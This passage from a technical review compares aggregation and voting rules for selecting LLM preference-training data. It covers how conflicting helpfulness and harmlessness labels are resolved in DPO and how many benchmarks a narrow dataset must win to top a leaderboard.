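Dai and colleagues report that training for four epochs on 15% of the data, selected with BIDS, produced a better model than training for one epoch on the full dataset. Which model is better depends on the rule for comparing them. The BIDS model had a higher average score (47.1 against 46.9), but the full-data model scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks. The BIDS model's average was higher because of IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where it scored 23.4 against 17.5. A developer who mainly needs mathematics and code would do better with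 the full dataset.

ICONS and BIDS both argue against comparing raw influence scores across tasks. ICONS favors examples that help many tasks, while BIDS favors examples that help the tasks the selection has neglected so far. BIDS seems more promising for safety, because it would keep selecting examples that help on a refusal test until that test was no longer neglected. However, the studies used different models and data, and neither compared the two methods directly.

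### Which answer counts as chosen

In preference data, an aggregation rule can change both whether the developer selects an example and what the model learns from it. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 rated each response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, as *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes. To train with DPO, the developer has to turn these ratings into one choice between two responses.

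If one response is better on all four criteria, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto labels it as chosen. If the criteria disagree, the developer can reverse the label by putting all the weight on a criterion that favors the other response. *CoPL* (2025), a study of personalized models, uses a version of UltraFeedback in which each simulated user labels pairs by a single criterion. One variant keeps only the pairs on which two criteria disagree.

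The weights can therefore change the label for exactly the pairs with such a conflict. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of these pairs in two datasets. In BeaverTails, helpfulness and harmlessness favored different responses in 54% of pairs. In HelpSteer, which rates several aspects of helpfulness, the figure was 12% with three criteria and 18% with five.

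Vu and colleagues found higher rates of conflict among the pairs their method selected: 50–60% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% for UltraFeedback and 58–80% for HelpSteer. These rates aren't typical of the original datasets, because the models in training wrote new responses, reward models judged them, and the method tends to select conflicting pairs.

With only two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, a majority vote always ties on a conflicting pair. The developer has to set weights, give one objective priority (as safe-first relabelling does), or drop the pair. For data like BeaverTails, that decision determines the labels of more than half the pairs.

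The rule matters much less when objectives rarely disagree. In one experiment in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), summary quality and faithfulness to the source rarely conflicted, and even training a separate model for each set of weights produced only slightly different results. A developer can measure how often the objectives conflict before spending much time on choosing weights.

### Dropping pairs on which the objectives disagree

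Keeping only the pairs on which all objectives agree avoids the need for weights. The evidence on whether this works is mixed.

Li and colleagues made training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs had conflicting labels. They trained models with different weights on two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. As the share of conflicts rose, the models did worse on both objectives. With 90% conflicts, one method did barely better than a model with no preference training. But reducing the conflicts narrowed the range of trade-offs the developer could reach by changing the weights.

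Vu and colleagues found the opposite. They ran their selection method with and without conflicting pairs, giving both versions the same number of labels. Excluding these pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The drop was largest for Qwen and Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, the one dataset with a harmlessness objective.

The mathematics of DPO helps explain how both can be true. Let *m* be the margin by which the model in training favors the first answer, and let σ be the logistic function, which converts that margin into a probability. If one objective prefers the first answer and has weight *w*, and the other prefers the second and has weight 1 − *w*, the combined loss is

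−*w* · log σ(*m*) − (1 − *w*) · log σ(−*m*).

The loss is lowest when σ(*m*) = *w*. With equal weights, training on the pair teaches the model to be indifferent between the two answers. With a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness, the model learns to favor the harmless answer with a probability of 0.9. A conflicting pair therefore contains information about the trade-off, but it changes the model less than a pair on which both objectives agree. It makes sense that a dataset almost entirely of such pairs would teach little, and that removing them would make the model less responsive to the weights.

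The selection method matters too. Li and colleagues drew their conflicting pairs at random, while OGC-DPO picks pairs on which the model is expected to disagree with at least one objective. If the objectives agree and the model already agrees with them, another label adds little. On a conflicting pair, the model can't agree with both objectives, so at least one label will provide new information. OGC-DPO also uses a method designed for conflicts to combine the objectives' gradients.

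The evidence for dropping all conflicting pairs is therefore weak, and doing so would remove the very examples in which helpfulness and safety conflict. Li and colleagues instead had models write a third response, and kept it if the scoring models rated it higher than both originals on every objective. They then paired it with each original as the preferred response, so the developer no longer needs an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety for that example. On BeaverTails, this improved the helpfulness score by an average of 2.1 points and the harmlessness score by 3.0 compared with other methods.

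Pooling the objectives can also cause problems in the reward models that supply labels. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained on only one. This is consistent with the HH-RLHF experiment described earlier, in which a pooled reward model still preferred many harmful answers. A developer who wants to weigh the two goals should probably keep their scores separate for as long as possible.

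### Combining two estimates of the same preference

Sometimes both scores are noisy estimates of which answer is better overall. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combined two such estimates for each preference pair. One came from an external reward model. The other measured how much a little DPO training moved a small model toward the chosen answer. The two estimates were only weakly correlated.

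Their method, BeeS, converts each estimate to a probability that the label is right. If the probabilities are *p* and *q*, the combined probability is

*pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

Two estimates of 0.9 give 0.99, while estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so a pair needs high estimates from both sources to rank near the top. The researchers used each rule to select 2,000 pairs from three datasets, trained Llama-3.2-3B on them, and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

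| Pairs selected by | Summaries (TL;DR) | Dialogue (HH) | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| External reward model | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Small DPO model | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Both (BeeS) | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| No selection (all pairs) | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Each source alone did worse than random selection on one dataset, while the combination did well on all three. This fits Condorcet's jury theorem. Like the theorem, the formula assumes that the two sources' errors are independent given the right answer. The table doesn't include a simple average of the two estimates, so it is better evidence for using two sources than for this particular formula.

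Applying the formula to a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score would wrongly treat them as two estimates of one quality. A pair whose chosen answer is safe but unhelpful would get a middling probability, and pairs where safety and helpfulness agree would be selected instead. The method would then remove many of the conflicting pairs that Vu and colleagues found useful.

### Re-ranking published leaderboards

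Most studies that directly compare voting rules use them to rank models. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin and colleagues applied several rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE. On GLUE, the mean, the Borda count and four other rules put the same system first. SuperGLUE had no Condorcet winner. The mean and the Borda count both chose the same AI system there, but three other rules chose the human baseline, which is the score of people who took the tests.

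Plurality, one of those three, counts only first places, and people came first on several tasks. On GLUE, the same rule raised the human baseline by 13 places to second. A specialist dataset could benefit in the same way. Code-Preference-Pairs comes first on three of the 14 benchmarks for Llama, as many as ORPO, although it has the lowest mean of the five.

The full rankings are harder to interpret. Kendall's tau between the mean and the Borda count was only 0.41 on GLUE, although the two rules agreed on the top seven and bottom seven systems. Colombo and colleagues found a tau of 0.92 on the same benchmark using more systems. The agreement at the top matters more to a developer, who needs only one winner.

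Rofin and colleagues also counted how often the order of two randomly chosen systems changed as they added the others one by one. On GLUE, the order changed an average of 8.0 times under the Borda count and 2.8 times under Copeland's rule, which ranks systems by their majority wins minus their majority losses. It never changed under the mean, as expected.

Another of their experiments is closer to choosing between safety and capability. They compared seven language models on performance, computational efficiency and social bias. DeBERTa had the best average performance but was inefficient and mediocre on the bias tests. Each task had four measures of efficiency, so a plain Borda count favored small, efficient models. DistilBERT won when the researchers gave performance 40% of the weight and efficiency and bias 30% each. ALBERT won when they first ranked the models within each of these three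 groups and then combined the rankings with the same weights.

The same choice arises with safety and capability tests. In Example One, ranking within each group first gives the order A, B, C for capability and B, C, A for safety. A Borda count of these rankings gives B 3 points, A 2 and C 1. In Example Two, the same procedure gives P, Q and R 3 points each. Grouping stops the number of tests in each group from deciding the winner, but it may produce a tie.

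The framework can also search for weights that would make a given candidate the Condorcet winner. On SuperGLUE, such weights existed for 10 of the 22 systems. T5, for example, could win if two scores each had half the weight. A developer can use this search to drop datasets that cannot win under any weights. But passing the test is only weak evidence in a dataset's favor, because any dataset that comes first on one benchmark can win if that benchmark gets all the weight.

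### How many benchmarks a narrow dataset must win

A dataset can contain many examples that resemble a few benchmarks, by accident or by design. A model trained on it may then do extremely well on those benchmarks without being better in general. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks such training must cover to put a model first under different rules. They assumed that the training gives the model a perfect score on the covered tasks and changes nothing else.

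Under the mean, a model that trails the leader by an average of Δ over *n* tasks needs to gain *n*Δ points in total to catch up. It can do this on the fewest tasks by starting with those where its score is lowest, since they have the most room for improvement. Mean win rate, which gives the Borda order when there are no ties, requires the model to overtake many rivals on many tasks. Finding the smallest sufficient set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count, but ordinary software can find it for benchmarks of this size.

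The researchers repeated the calculation for every model on two leaderboards. The table gives the median number of tasks.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |
| Median | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |

Mean win rate is clearly the hardest rule to exploit with a typical model. But a typical model on these leaderboards scores far below the leader, while candidate datasets often have similar scores. The rules differ less for models near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could put 0.98% of models first under the mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority.

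The order of the rules, from easiest to hardest to exploit, can also change when there are few candidates. In Example One, suppose the developer adds benchmark questions to dataset C until its model gets perfect scores on some tests. C wins under the mean with one perfect score, under the Borda count with two, and under pairwise majority with three. With only three candidates, each first place is worth two Borda points, so C can catch up quickly. The finding that mean win rate is hardest to exploit therefore may not hold for a short list of datasets.

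In real data too, high scores on a few benchmarks can outweigh a low average on the rest when datasets are ranked by their mean. On Qwen, Code-Preference-Pairs scores highest on both coding tests but has a low average on the other twelve benchmarks. If TuluDPO is unavailable and the developer adds two more coding tests with the same results as the first two, Code-Preference-Pairs has the highest mean, 60.23 against 59.81 for ORPO. Under pairwise majority, it still loses to UltraFeedback by twelve benchmarks to four.

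Majority rule and mean win rate also have drawbacks. HELM originally used mean win rate because its tests had different units. A newer version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared. A developer with a short list of candidates that may change has the same reason to prefer the mean. The developer can guard against narrow data by removing examples that overlap with the tests and by keeping a few benchmarks that nobody uses to build the datasets.
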